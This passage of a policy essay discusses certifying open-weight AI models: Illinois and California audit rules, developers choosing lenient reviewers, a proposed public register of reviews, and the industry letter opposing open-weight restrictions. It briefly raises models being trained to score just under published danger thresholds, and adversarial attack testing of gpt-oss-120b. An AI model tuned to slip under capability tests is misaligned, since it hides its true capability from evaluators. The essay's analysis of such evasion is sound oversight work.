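This is a reason to keep certificates narrow. While the science is immature, a certificate can accurately state that a named model stayed below published thresholds under a described attack, but not that the model is safe. Refusing to certify models does not prevent false assurance either, since developers can still describe outside advice as validation, as OpenAI did. Illinois will prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

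The developer also chooses and pays the reviewer, so it could choose a lenient one or look for a second opinion if the first reviewer refused. The Illinois and California rules allow developers to pay assessors but prohibit payment that depends on the result. They don't stop a developer from choosing among assessors. Only Illinois makes the developer publish the audit report, with redactions, so under the California laws a company could receive a critical report and never mention it.

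A public register of reviews could prevent much of this. The developer would record the reviewer's name and the model's identity before each review began, and the register would later show the verdict or that none had been published. Anyone could then see when a model had been reviewed several times but had only one published verdict. This is an inference from the gpt-oss case rather than an existing proposal, and it wouldn't stop developers from choosing a sympathetic reviewer. To prevent that, a public body would have to assign reviewers, which would be slower and would need qualified staff.

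Publishing the criteria might also help attackers, since a detailed test of dangerous knowledge could reveal which steps are difficult, and a full description of an attack could serve as instructions. But a certificate doesn't require publishing either. A threshold such as 54% on ProtocolQA reveals nothing about how to make a weapon, and the questions can stay private.

The Illinois act offers a reasonable compromise for the rest. The auditor sees everything it needs, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may limit note-taking and copying. The developer can redact the published report to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as safety allows. If OpenAI had followed that rule when it asked METR to delete a reference to an earlier draft, it would have had to justify the deletion itself.

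If the threshold is published, developers may train their models to score just below it. A reviewer could reduce this risk by holding back some questions or by using a new test that it had registered but not shown to the developer.

The burden on small developers is a more serious practical problem. OpenAI's threat model allowed for a budget of several million dollars, and Casper and colleagues describe testing every form of attack as computationally prohibitive. If every open release needed a comparable test, universities and start-ups might stop releasing models, and most of the remaining releases would come from large companies.

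The lighter treatment that Concordia AI and Z.ai propose for models well below the frontier would help. The Illinois revenue and computing thresholds also spare small companies, but gpt-oss suggests that computing power is a poor guide to danger. A better rule would require a cheap capability test on every substantial open release, and an outside attack only if a model came close to a registered threshold. A start-up with a small translation model would have little to do, while one that had improved a large model's biology skills would need a serious review. Voluntary certification, as in California, would burden both less, but the developers of the most worrying models could decline it.

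### The case against restricting open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, they accepted that such models pose "real and distinct risks" but argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and allow more people to find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate new threats.

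Concordia AI and Z.ai list other benefits of open models. Hospitals and other organisations can run them without sending sensitive data elsewhere, communities can adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect, and researchers can study internal workings that closed companies keep private. Open models also prevent a few companies from controlling access to AI.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, but those interests don't show which side is right.

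The letter's argument about defence is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can use the same model to find a flaw and defenders can repair it. It is weaker in biology, where defences take much longer to build. The argument about transparency also applies better to some kinds of testing than to others. Public weights let anyone look for flaws, but no outside team appears to have published a comparable repeat of OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss-120b.

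A voluntary certificate is compatible with the letter's position, since developers could still release whatever they wanted and users would know more. A law that required a certificate before release would be closer to what the signatories oppose, because refusing a certificate would amount to banning the model's release. The companies could reasonably object that the tests are too immature to decide whether a model can be released, and the lack of agreed standards supports that objection.

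The main argument on the other side is that wrongly approving a certificate is worse than wrongly refusing one, because a developer who is refused can repeat the tests and release the model later, but nobody can take back released weights. Delay still does harm, especially to defenders who could use the model now, but a developer can reduce that harm by giving them hosted access while the review continues.
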